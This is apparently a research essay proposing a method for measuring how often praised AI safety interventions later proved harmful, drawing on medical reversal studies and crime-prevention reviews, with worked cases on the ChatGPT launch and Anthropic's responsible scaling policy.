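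A confirmed verdict is weaker evidence than two independent findings because the rules required a confirming review to include the original trial, so that trial's results counted twice. The researchers also did not grade the quality of the reviews. They kept nicotine patches on the list even though the review they cite found that nicotine replacement raised quitting rates in late pregnancy by about 40 percent. That benefit disappeared when trials that had no placebo and might have been biased were excluded. Keeping the patches on the list is defensible, but another team could have decided differently.

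The second check was also one-sided, because the researchers searched for reviews that might overturn a reversal but not for reviews that might overturn a favourable or inconclusive trial. It could therefore lower the number of reversals but not raise it.

The headline figure of 396 also includes some double counting. It is a count of trials, so the number of separate practices must be somewhat lower. Two of the 20 worked examples, for instance, are trials of the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. In one trial, patients who had this operation were 28 percent more likely to die within five years than patients whose surgeons had stopped the heart. The other trial found no meaningful difference.

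### Crime prevention that increased crime

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) counts harmful results in 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention programmes aimed at individuals, from parent training to military-style boot camps for offenders. The reviews contained 574 studies with 645 measurements of an effect on crime. A result counted as harmful only if the people in the programme offended significantly more than those in the comparison group.

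Of the 645 results, 22 (3.4 percent) were harmful, 232 were desirable and 391 showed no significant effect. Each harmful result came from a different study, so harm occurred in 3.8 percent of studies, or about one in 26. Among the 254 results that showed a significant effect, almost 9 percent were harmful.

The averages also hide large differences between types of programme:

| Programme | Studies with a harmful result | All studies | Share |
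|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight (prison visits meant to frighten young offenders) | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Second responder (follow-up visits after family violence) | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Boot camps | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| Drug courts | 5 | 154 | 3% |
| Anti-bullying in schools | 1 | 53 | 2% |

Seven of the 15 types, including mentoring and cognitive behavioural therapy, had no harmful results. The rate for a single type, such as Scared Straight's high rate or mentoring's rate of zero, is therefore a poor guide to crime prevention as a whole. The Scared Straight figure also comes from only seven studies, so one more or one fewer harmful result would change it by 14 percentage points.

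Some of the 22 studies may have found harm by chance. By the usual convention, about 5 percent of studies of a useless programme will show a significant effect, and half of those will look harmful. If none of the 645 measurements reflected a real effect, about 16 would still look harmful. The number of false alarms is probably lower, because many of the programmes did work, but small studies can easily miss real harm. Welsh and Rocque say they can't rule out sampling error where harmful results were rare, and they don't treat one harmful result as proof that a whole programme does harm. Ten of the 22 studies also reported good or neutral effects on other outcomes.

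Only three of the 22 studies were randomised experiments. The others compared groups that were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start. About two-thirds of the 22 were unpublished, mostly dissertations and government reports. A search limited to published work would have found only seven of the 22 harmful results.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The most famous harmful programme in criminology is missing from that count. Richard Clark Cabot started it in Massachusetts in 1935 to prevent delinquency. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes its participants as 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13. The organisers randomly assigned half of them to about five years of counselling and other help. *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* (McCord, 1990) explains that the organisers included well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones and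 did not rely on volunteers, so keener families can't explain a difference between the groups.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in criminal behaviour, according to Northeastern University. Joan McCord then traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended, using court and hospital records among other sources. Those who had received help were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, suffered from alcoholism or mental illness, and died before age 35. Yet many of them thought well of the programme, and their own assessments suggested it had helped (McCord, 1978, *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*).

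The men knew what their counsellors had done for them, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without the counselling. Praise from the people an action was meant to help is therefore weak evidence of whether it helped or harmed them, though this is the kind of praise that makes an action celebrated.

Whether the programme was judged harmful also depended on when its effects were measured. A count that closed in 1960 would have listed it as having no effect on crime. Welsh and Rocque accept that after an even longer follow-up it could have no longer been classed as harmful, if the differences in violence and death had faded. Welsh later led a fourth follow-up to see whether the effect on mortality had lasted into old age. McCord's finding is best read as applying to the men's lives up to the 1970s.

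None of the 15 systematic reviews included the project, so Welsh and Rocque left it out, along with another well-known programme that had done harm. They thought it would be wrong to add famous cases after the fact. Adding both would have raised the harmful share only from 3.8 to 4.2 percent, because the denominator was large. In a list of 20 celebrated AI safety actions, two extra cases of harm would raise the share much more.

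### What AI safety can borrow

Some of these methods, such as fixed inclusion rules, need no experiment. The medical teams counted a practice as established only if guidelines recommended it or they could show its use outside trials. For AI safety, praise in documents of the time can serve as evidence that an intervention was established, though the threshold will always be arguable. A peer reviewer asked Herrera-Perez and colleagues whether their definition was too permissive, and they conceded that some practices on their list might not have been in wide use.

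A count of AI safety interventions could just as easily include an inconclusive category. Herrera-Perez and colleagues used one for the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, which helped stroke patients live longer but did not improve how well they functioned. Experts disagreed about which outcome mattered more. An AI safety action that improves research but also speeds up AI raises the same problem, and classifying it as good or bad would hide the disagreement.

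The medical teams also had two people code each article independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and practising doctors then reviewed every reversal. A count of AI safety actions could use the same process, but reviewers should check the favourable verdicts as well as the damning ones. The three-journal study took 7,000 person-hours and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though a list of a few dozen actions would take far less time and money.

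Most AI safety interventions have no equivalent of these trials. Doctors can give a drug to thousands of people and withhold it from thousands more, but OpenAI was founded only once. A drug also usually affects only the patient who takes it, while a new AI company changes what its rivals, funders and governments do, leaving no unaffected part of the field for comparison. Any of these rates could therefore only be a rough starting guess for AI safety. Grouping similar actions, such as open letters or research grants, would help a little, but the groups would be small, and two letters with different signatories in different years are much less alike than two doses of a drug.

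## Deciding what counts as harm

A good medical trial fixes its main outcome before the first patient enrols. Anyone who counts harmful AI safety interventions has to fix the yardstick just as early. Most published arguments about the field rely on one of these four:

| Yardstick | What people can observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Release dates, spending, the length of task a model can finish | How fast progress would have been without the action |
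| Safety knowledge relative to capability | Research papers, working safeguards, attempts to break them | How much knowledge more capable systems will need |
| Quality of the public and government response | Laws, hearings, polls, company policies | Whether the action caused the response, and whether the response is any good |
| Probability of catastrophe | Nothing directly | Everything |

The speed of AI progress is the easiest to measure. The second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts about whether the AI safety community has passed the point of no return, cites a chart by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR found in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend held up or even accelerated over the next year. But the chart doesn't show what the trend would have been without a particular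 action.

Any claim that an intervention sped up or slowed down AI also needs to specify a period, because of the overhang argument. *What just happened?* quotes Christiano's version, that more investment in language models now would "significantly slow down progress later". He also thought it much better for training a transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since low spending leaves more room for a rapid increase. If he is right, an action can speed AI up this year and slow it down in the years that matter most, but a count made today can only include the effects on speed so far.

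The ratio of safety knowledge (*S*) to AI capability (*C*) is the measure closest to the field's own plan. An action that raises both improves the ratio only if it raises *S* by the larger percentage. For example, if *S* rises from 10 to 12 and *C* from 100 to 130, researchers know a fifth more about safety, but *S/C* falls from 0.10 to about 0.09. In practice, nobody has units for *S*, and it is often unclear whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work. Ngo's example is automating alignment research, since a model that gets better at it will also get better at capabilities research.

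Attention from governments is easy to see, but it may lead them to regulate AI or to start AI projects of their own. Ngo says he has talked to several people in AI governance who were considering a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values.

Most people in the field ultimately care about the probability of catastrophe, but they have to estimate it from the other three measures by guessing how each one translates into that probability.

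### One launch, four answers

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 wouldn't qualify for the count, because there is no good evidence that OpenAI did it mainly to reduce risk. Ngo, who worked there at the time, doesn't clearly remember whether the team justified it in safety terms. But the launch is a useful test of the yardsticks for harm, because people have both blamed it for raising AI risk and credited it with lowering it.

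If speeding up AI development counts as harm, the launch of ChatGPT did harm. Ngo says the launch brought many billions of dollars into AI, and that ChatGPT grew faster than any product before it. By this measure the launch was harmful regardless of how much RLHF contributed to its success.

The launch of ChatGPT did good if judged by the public and government response. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute credited developments like ChatGPT with widening the range of ideas that people were willing to discuss. He wrote that policymakers and others were talking much more about the risk of extinction and that the discussion had improved, which he called "a glimmer of hope". His praise carries some weight because the institute is deeply pessimistic about AI and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.

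The verdict also dates from January 2024. By April 2026, according to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the US administration explicitly opposed AI safety and had opposed or revoked many of the developments that had looked like good signs. This weakened the case that the launch helped, though it may still have done so, since the government might have been even less interested without it.

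The launch's effect on safety knowledge relative to capability is much harder to judge. Far more people work on AI safety than in 2022, and they have better models to study. A commenter on the same post pointed out that most of the interesting or worrying behaviour doesn't appear in small models. But the launch also helped pay for larger models. Capability plausibly grew by a larger percentage than safety knowledge, though nobody has shown this.

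Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lost time raised the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The launch did good if the better response from governments lowered that chance by more than 2 points, and harm if it lowered it by less. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell whether the launch did good or harm.

### Pessimization as a test

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals. He applies the term to people and communities, but it can also be used to test a single intervention, which avoids some of these problems. An evaluator finds the goal that people stated at the time, chooses a measure of it, and checks whether the intervention made that measure worse.

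Judging a group by its own goal means nobody has to decide whether acceleration is good, a question Ngo leaves open. Someone who thinks faster AI will cure diseases and someone who thinks it will kill everybody could agree that a group set out to slow AI down and sped it up. The goal is also on record before the result, so the judge can't invent a convenient one afterwards. A commenter discussing the essay in Palladium applied much the same test to the whole movement, saying it had achieved the "exact opposite" of its goals by sparking an arms race, but still saw merit in slowing AI down.

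The test still relies on a counterfactual. If alignment researchers accelerated AI, then it would have advanced more slowly without them, and Ngo himself thinks nobody can reliably evaluate that kind of claim.

A stated goal can also be mistaken. If slower AI would have been worse for the world, people whose attempts to slow it backfired did good by accident. Conversely, a campaign that won a pause would pass the test even if Belrose is right that a pause makes things worse.

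Whether an intervention did harm also depends on which goal it is judged against. WebGPT was meant to make models more honest, and there is no reason to think it made them less so. But Ngo thinks it set back the field's wider goal of advancing alignment faster than capabilities.

Some goals are never published. Ngo complains that Amodei did not publicly discuss his intention for Anthropic to avoid advancing capabilities, which made it harder for anyone to object when the company advanced them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says that many people were told Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later heard that it had never promised this. A company that commits to little in writing is unlikely to fail the test, even if it did as much harm as a company that committed to more.

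### Complaints from opposite sides

One reader of McLean's 17 interviews noticed that the alleged mistakes split into two sets of complaints, each directed at the people making the other. The first set is that the field is too theoretical, insular and extreme, and should stop campaigning for a pause. The second is that it should think more independently, keep its distance from the leading AI companies and do more on policy. The reader added that the two aren't strictly opposed, since someone could think both that campaigners overrate a pause and that the field underrates other policy work.

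Counting every intervention that any critic calls harmful makes harm look more common than any one critic believes it is. Suppose a list has 20 interventions (these numbers are invented too). People who distrust the companies say five of them, all grants and research projects, did harm by speeding up AI. People who distrust the campaigners say four others, all letters and protests, did harm by polarising the debate. Together that makes nine out of 20, or 45 percent, but the first group would put the share at 25 percent and the second at 20 percent.

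Both sets of critics might be right, in which case the correct figure would be 45 percent. To establish that, someone would have to judge all nine cases by the same standard and find harm in each. Until then, the combined total is only the number of actions that someone has condemned. If each side also defends the actions the other condemns, all nine are disputed.

### When a promise lapses

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR said that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

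Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano called it "a significant step in the right direction" and guessed that a very good policy of this kind could cut risk perhaps tenfold. But he had helped refine and promote the idea, so the policy would count as celebrated only if someone less involved had also praised it.

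Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company kept all its existing protections but turned some tougher future ones, such as security against state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. They also note that the old policy let Anthropic lower its standards if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards.

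Many people were angry about the change, but a policy's lapse doesn't undo the good it did. If a policy does 4 units of good a year for two and a half years and then stops working, it has still done 10 units of good. To show that the 2023 policy did harm, a critic needs to show that the world is worse off than if Anthropic had never published it. The second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author co-wrote an early post proposing such policies, says only that the original vision "seems unlikely to work", which is a judgment that it failed rather than that it did harm.

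Some evidence suggests that the policy did good at first. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own record, said the policy had pushed it to develop better filters against misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very like the old policy, but he is unsure whether that was worth the effort.

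#### Did it displace legislation?

The most serious charge is that voluntary policies took the place of laws. Christiano set out this test in advance, saying that he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely and would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. Others were already making the charge. An article published by OMFIF (2023), a financial think tank, said the policies codified some companies' belief that they should be allowed to keep racing as long as they ran tests, and that there was some evidence of companies opposing meaningful regulation. A reply to Christiano's essay said the policies supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* expected the framework "to be negative by default". These were forecasts, so they can't settle whether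 the policies did harm.

Later events mostly count against them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund say the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

A critic could still argue that lawmakers copied a weak model when they might have passed a stronger law. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thinks politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, the voluntary policies may have led to minimal laws in places that would otherwise have had none, but held back places that were ready to go further. A tougher bill that lawmakers weakened or dropped while citing the companies'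 promises would be good evidence that the policies displaced stronger laws. A record of companies using their policies to lobby against such a bill would help, but the critic would also need to show that the bill could have passed.

#### Other ways it could have done harm

In 2023, METR warned of another danger, that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, which could increase the risk. There is no sign that this happened, because the old policy never seems to have made Anthropic pause.

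False reassurance is a stronger candidate. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that this made it socially acceptable to work there. If people joined Anthropic or stopped opposing it because they believed in the pause, the policy may have helped to speed up the race. Testing this would mean asking those people what they would have done otherwise. Habryka also says that the old policy was "obviously unworkable and should have never been published". This is the harshest judgement of the original policy, but it concerns whether publishing it was wise, not how much damage followed.

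Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to find that models had not crossed the higher danger thresholds, because declaring that one had could have forced a pause. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also worries that the policy drew attention to protecting the files that contain the company's models, at the expense of less glamorous security work. These are real drawbacks, and Karnofsky was well placed to see them, though he was also arguing for the policy's replacement.

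The policy may also have diverted effort from other work. The first part of *Have we already lost?*, posted to LessWrong in April 2026, describes the plan for AI safety as its author understood it in 2024. The plan assumed that halting AI development in the near future was infeasible, so the leading way to gain time was through voluntary conditional commitments and government red lines. The community put a lot of effort into this plan, including the tests of AI models that such commitments need. Little was lost if the assumption was right, but the loss could have been enormous if a binding halt was achievable. One commenter doubted that this had been the whole field's plan and said that others had worked to preserve alternatives.

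Breaking a promise can do damage that never making it would have avoided. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's retreat from its commitments made trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They think whether the change does net good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react. A count of interventions should therefore list the policy's adoption in 2023 and its revision in 2026 separately. Otherwise a critic could blame the original policy for all the damage done by its abandonment and ignore any good it did in the years between.

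### A coding rule

For each intervention and each yardstick, a coder should record one of four results:

- *Reversed*: the published verdicts agree that the intervention made things worse on that yardstick than they would have been without it.
- *Reaffirmed*: the published verdicts agree that it made things better.
- *Contested*: reasoned verdicts on the same yardstick point in opposite directions.
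- *No verdict*: nobody has published a reasoned judgement that it helped or harmed on that yardstick.

Forecasts and complaints about broken promises don't count as verdicts. If people have judged that an intervention failed or lapsed, but not that it did harm, the code is "no verdict", with a note recording their judgment. Without the note, a later correction for unjudged interventions would count it as one nobody had assessed. Pessimization gets its own column, which records the stated goal and the document it comes from.

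Each code also needs the date of the latest verdict it is based on and, for a policy, the version judged. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, so a verdict on "the policy" could refer to several different texts.

Applied to the two examples, the rule gives:

| Yardstick | ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 |
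|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Reversed (2026) | No verdict |
| Safety knowledge relative to capability | No verdict | Reaffirmed (February 2026), by insiders |
| Public and government response | Reaffirmed (January 2024) | Reaffirmed (2026) |
| Probability of catastrophe | No verdict | No verdict; pause pledge lapsed |

The ChatGPT column is only an illustration, since the launch doesn't qualify for the count. Some codes for Anthropic's policy could change with little new evidence. For example, one well-documented case of lawmakers abandoning a bill because of voluntary promises would change the policy's code for the government response to "contested". The 2026 revision is harder to code because the published judgements mix predictions about other companies with claims about damage already done.

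The reversal share should be calculated separately for each yardstick, and given as a range when some cases are contested. Suppose that, on speed, 2 of 20 interventions are reversed, 5 are contested, 6 are reaffirmed and 7 have no verdict. The share is then 10 percent if none of the contested cases did harm, and 35 percent (7 of 20) if all of them did. Both figures assume that none of the seven interventions without a verdict did harm.

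## Choosing which actions to count

A list of famous failures can't give a rate of harm, because it has no denominator. Adding a few successes from memory doesn't help much, since people mostly remember the actions that turned out very well or very badly.

Starting from complaints and looking for the actions behind them can overstate how often interventions did harm, as the first large round of AI safety grants shows. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the non-profit had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk. One grant went to Paul Christiano, who proposed to study AI systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done. Someone who blames Christiano's later work on human feedback for speeding up AI may well find this grant when looking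 for that work's origins. They are much less likely to find Manuela Veloso's project on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, or Heather Roff's on keeping weapons under human control. If Christiano's grant did harm, which would need separate evidence, this search would count one harmful grant out of one, whereas checking every grant in the announcement would count at least one out of 37.

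The list therefore has to be complete before anyone judges the actions on it. Its compilers must decide what counts as a single entry, which years to cover, what evidence shows that people celebrated an action, and what counts as AI safety. Most people who know the field well enough to compile the list already know how the notorious cases were judged, so they should publish their rules first and let others check whether they followed them.

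### What makes one entry

Grants are the easiest unit to work with. Open Philanthropy's record of its contribution to the 2015 programme gives the amount ($1,186,000), the recipient and the purpose. But funders often renew grants. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, on Issa Rice's website, lists four grants from Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) between 2016 and 2020. Someone who thinks MIRI did harm could count these as four harmful grants or as one.

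Papers are usually too small a unit to count, because one research programme can produce dozens. Programmes are closer to what people argue about, but it is hard to say where one stops and the next begins. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* sorts the field by research agenda and acknowledges that its categories overlap substantially. *AI Safety Interventions* mostly sorts by technique instead, so RLHF is one entry and adversarial training is another. No particular person or group decides that a technique should exist, so it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

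A company is too large to be a single entry. OpenAI has published research, adopted policies and released products, and no single verdict fits all of them, but its founding can be an entry.

The best unit to count is a decision that an identifiable person or body could have made differently and that people at the time praised in its own right. A renewed grant counts as part of the original entry if its purpose is the same. A paper counts as part of the programme that produced it, even if somebody praised it separately, because papers would otherwise outnumber everything else.

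Splitting one action into several can greatly change the share of interventions judged harmful. Suppose a list has nine interventions that were not judged harmful, plus OpenAI, which a published critic says did harm. A compiler could enter OpenAI once, or split it into its founding, Open Philanthropy's grant to it, its RLHF research, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If the compiler applies the critic's verdict to all five entries, the share rises from 10% (1 of 10) to 36% (5 of 14).

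| How the compiler enters OpenAI | Entries | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| As five entries, with the verdict applied to all | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| As three entries, without the two products, with the verdict applied to all | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| As the same three entries, with the verdict applied to the founding only | 12 | 1 | 8% |

The last of the four rows is the best. ChatGPT and GPT-3 don't qualify for the count because OpenAI didn't build either of them mainly to reduce risk. The other three were separate decisions. For example, Open Philanthropy could have refused the grant without undoing the founding. A verdict should count only against the entry it is about. If the critic also has reasons for thinking the grant did harm, that is a second verdict.

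Combining actions into one entry can also hide harm. If one of the 37 grants from 2015 did harm and the other 36 did good, a compiler who lists each grant finds a reversal share of 3 percent, while one who lists the programme as a single entry may find no reversal. The announcement presented the programme as the achievement, so the programme is the right entry unless people also praised particular grants. When the programme is the entry, its code should include a note about any grant that did harm.

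### Which years, and whose praise

A reasonable period is 2014 to 2024, which starts with the founding of the Future of Life Institute and ends well after the first government safety institutes opened. It leaves at least 21 months, up to October 2026, for people to judge each action. Later actions have had less time to go wrong, so the report should show the share that did harm for 2014 to 2019 beside the share for 2020 to 2024. The period includes Anthropic's original scaling policy of 2023 but not the 2026 revision.

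Praise from people with no stake in an action can be hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quoted Veloso, Francesca Rossi and Thomas Dietterich praising the programme, and all three had just won grants from it. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* called the institute's request for proposals "an important step" for the field, but GiveWell had helped to create Open Philanthropy, which was adding its own money. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced that her research project had won one of the grants and said the project was a big fan of the institute.

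This praise may be sincere, but it all comes from people who were paying for the programme or receiving money from it. Praise should count only if it dates from within a year of the action and comes from someone who didn't take part in the action, fund it or receive money from it. These quotations therefore wouldn't qualify the 2015 programme for the list, though newspapers and forums from that year might contain others that would. The more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause took part in that action, so the letter can qualify only if someone who didn't sign it praised it within a year.

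The praise must also be for the intervention itself. Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to MIRI partly by citing an outside researcher's very positive review of one of MIRI's papers. The reviewer was praising MIRI's research, so the review doesn't count as praise for the grant.

Mild praise is enough for an action to count. The first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, qualifies because some commentators on LessWrong called it a partial step in the right direction, according to Timelines Wiki. Requiring enthusiasm would mean deciding how much is enough, and two people compiling the list would rarely agree on that.

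### Where to look for candidates

Together, four sources cover much of the field. The first three consist of documents written at the time, and the fourth is a chronology that its editors have updated for years.

| Source | Size | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | 37 projects | One funder's first round, including work on jobs and weapons | Campaigns, laws and company policies |
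| Open Philanthropy's grant records | At least 30 grants or batches of grants, 2015 to 2022 | Work that one very large funder chose to support | Anything that needed no grant |
| Annual reviews by Larks | Six editions, 2016 to 2021 | Research by AI safety organisations | Secret research and most campaigning |
| Timelines Wiki | About 230 entries for 2014 to 2024 | Foundings, grants, publications, policies and summits | Actions that led to nothing |

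Grant records are the least affected by hindsight, because funders usually write down their reasons before they know the results. But they cover policy poorly. A list compiled only from grants would miss the pause letter, Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI.

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed AI safety research each year to help donors choose between organisations. The reviews are useful here because they list research and include praise from someone who didn't do the work. But Larks could only review what organisations published. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default, and Larks discussed in the reviews for that year and the next how much harder this made MIRI's work to judge. Larks also gave more attention to papers than to outreach, and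 declared many conflicts of interest in 2021.

Timelines Wiki is the broadest of the four, but its editors worked with hindsight. The entry for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda, mentions that the paper would become a landmark. For the years since 2000, the editors favoured commentary that was notable or changed the conversation, so entries for commentary that changed nothing are probably missing, although they belong in the denominator. Their absence makes both harm and success look more common than they were.

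The timeline has other gaps. About a quarter of its entries for 2014 to 2024 concern funding, but none of those is dated after November 2022. It omits the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, an early milestone for RLHF, and the 2023 statement in which researchers and company heads warned of the risk of extinction from AI. A compiler would also have to remove the entries for films and product launches.

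Lists compiled later help find actions that earlier lists missed. *AI Safety Interventions* includes laws, company policies and the campaign group PauseAI, but leaves out the founding of companies. A compiler should mark any action that appears only in a later list, because whoever made that list could have left out embarrassing cases.

The overlap between two sources can be used to estimate roughly how many interventions both have missed. Suppose one source yields 40 qualifying interventions and another yields 30, with 20 on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The number missing is probably higher than this, because famous interventions tend to appear in both sources and obscure ones in neither.

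### The disputed boundary

An action should count as an AI safety intervention if its stated purpose is AI safety, whoever took it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and filed the grant under AI safety. The grant counts even though the foundation isn't an AI safety organisation. A product doesn't count just because a well-known safety researcher helped to build it.

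*Company foundings* are the hardest actions to classify. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and OpenAI announced its founding that December, but people can still disagree about whether reducing the danger was its main purpose. The compiler should include the founding, because critics care about this case most, but mark its purpose as disputed so that including it doesn't decide the argument in their favour. The compiler should also report the share of harmful interventions with and without all disputed entries. The founding of Anthropic should be treated the same way, as should the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Many people who worried about AI safety supported his removal, but the reasons for it included alleged dishonesty as well as doubts about whether he could be trusted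 to build AI safely.

The 2022 US export controls on advanced chips to China don't qualify as an AI safety intervention, even if people in AI safety welcomed them, because the government justified them mainly on military and foreign policy grounds. A safety group's campaign for such controls could qualify as a separate entry.

Product work by safety teams has to be split into separate actions, each judged on its own. OpenAI didn't build the language model GPT-2 mainly to reduce risk, but in February 2019 it held back the full version, citing the danger of misuse. The decision to withhold the model is therefore a candidate for the list, though the model itself is not. Research on human feedback can also qualify if its authors presented it as safety work.

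A company could exploit this rule by calling its products safety work. Adam Scholl named the practice "safetywashing" in 2022, by analogy with greenwashing. Requiring outside praise excludes products that nobody believed were safety work. Products that fooled people will still be included, as they should be, because the count is meant to find actions that won praise for safety and then did harm.

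### Keeping failures in and afterthoughts out

Anyone who already knows how an action turned out has a reason to change what counts as an AI safety intervention. Defenders of the field can exclude failures, for instance by saying that OpenAI was never really part of AI safety, while critics can include anything that safety people had any part in, from GPT-3 to the chip controls.

Both methods can change the share greatly. Suppose that 4 of 20 interventions did harm, or 20 percent. A defender who says that three of those four were not safety interventions gets 1 of 17, or 6 percent. A critic who counts six harmful products as interventions gets 10 of 26, or 38 percent. The two could agree about the effects of every action and still report figures that differ by a factor of more than six.

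The list should include every action that people claimed as a success for AI safety at the time, and no others, so that neither critics nor defenders can change it in hindsight. For example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 as part of its work on AI safety. If somebody outside the deal praised the grant for that reason, it stays on the list no matter what OpenAI became. The rule also stops critics from adding ChatGPT for starting an AI race, and defenders from adding it for getting politicians to pay attention to AI.

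This rule leaves out work done out of public view, whether it helped or hurt, because people couldn't celebrate what they didn't know about. For example, it excludes a private conversation that persuaded a company to delay a model, and a secret research project that gave a competitor an idea.

### Weighting the entries

Weighting the entries is one way to allow for differences in their size. Money is the simplest weight, and using it can change the result a lot. Timelines Wiki gives amounts for 28 of its entries on Open Philanthropy's grants, totalling about $154 million. Two grants make up more than half of that: $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the $30 million for OpenAI.

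If only one grant were harmful, the reversal share would be 4 percent of entries, but it would be 19 percent of the money if that were the OpenAI grant and 36 percent if it were the Georgetown grant. Grants in the 2015 programme also varied in size. The programme set aside $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's research centre, about 30 times the $49,310 that Grace received.

Money is a bad measure of letters, laws and company policies, which can matter a great deal but cost little to write. Measuring by money also gives investments enormous weight. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If that round counted as an AI safety intervention, it would weigh nearly four times as much as all 28 Open Philanthropy entries combined.

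Counting people gives too much weight to actions that involve many people but little work from each. The pause letter had more than 30,000 signatories, while the first four classes of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship had 29 members in total, but signing a letter takes a minute and a fellowship can last five years. Years of work would be a fairer measure, though few organisations publish them.

The ideal weight for each intervention is the size of its effect. Measuring that requires working out what would have happened without the intervention, but two coders can each guess whether the effect was small, medium or large, without judging whether it was good or bad. They should do this before they read the verdicts, or they will be tempted to rate the effects of notorious cases as large.

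Size matters so much because the effects may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few interventions account for most of the total. In a Pareto distribution, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the largest fraction *p* of items accounts for a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total, where α sets how unequal the items are. When α is 1.16, the largest 20 percent of items account for 80 percent of the total, as in the familiar 80/20 rule, and the largest 1 percent account for 53 percent.

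If a list of 100 interventions fitted this pattern exactly, the largest would outweigh the other 99 combined, so its sign would decide the sign of the total. If 10 of the 100 did harm, and size made no difference to which ones, the total would have a 10 percent chance of being negative. The chance would be higher if ambitious actions go wrong more often than modest ones. Nobody has shown that AI safety follows this pattern, but anyone who publishes an unweighted share should also name the largest entries and give their codes.

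### A protocol for two people

1. Write down the period (2014 to 2024), the sources and the rules below, and publish them with a date before searching for verdicts.
2. Working separately, go through the grant records, the Larks reviews and the timeline. Note every action that might qualify, with its date and who took it. Use later lists only to fill gaps, and mark what comes from them.
3. Keep an action if a document of the time gives reducing risks from AI as its main purpose. If the documents conflict, keep it and mark the purpose as disputed.
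4. Find praise for its effect on safety, published within a year by someone who didn't carry out the action, pay for it or receive money from it. Save the document. If there is none, drop the action.
5. Split an entry only if it contains separate decisions that people praised separately. Merge renewed grants with the original, and papers with their programme.
6. Record the money and the years of work involved, where known, and guess whether the effect was small, medium or large, ignoring its sign.
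7. Compare the two lists. Divide the number of entries on both by the number on either. If each list has 40 entries and they share 36, agreement is 36 ÷ 44, or 82 percent. Below 80 percent, make the rules clearer and repeat steps 2 to 6. Above it, ask a third person to settle the differences.
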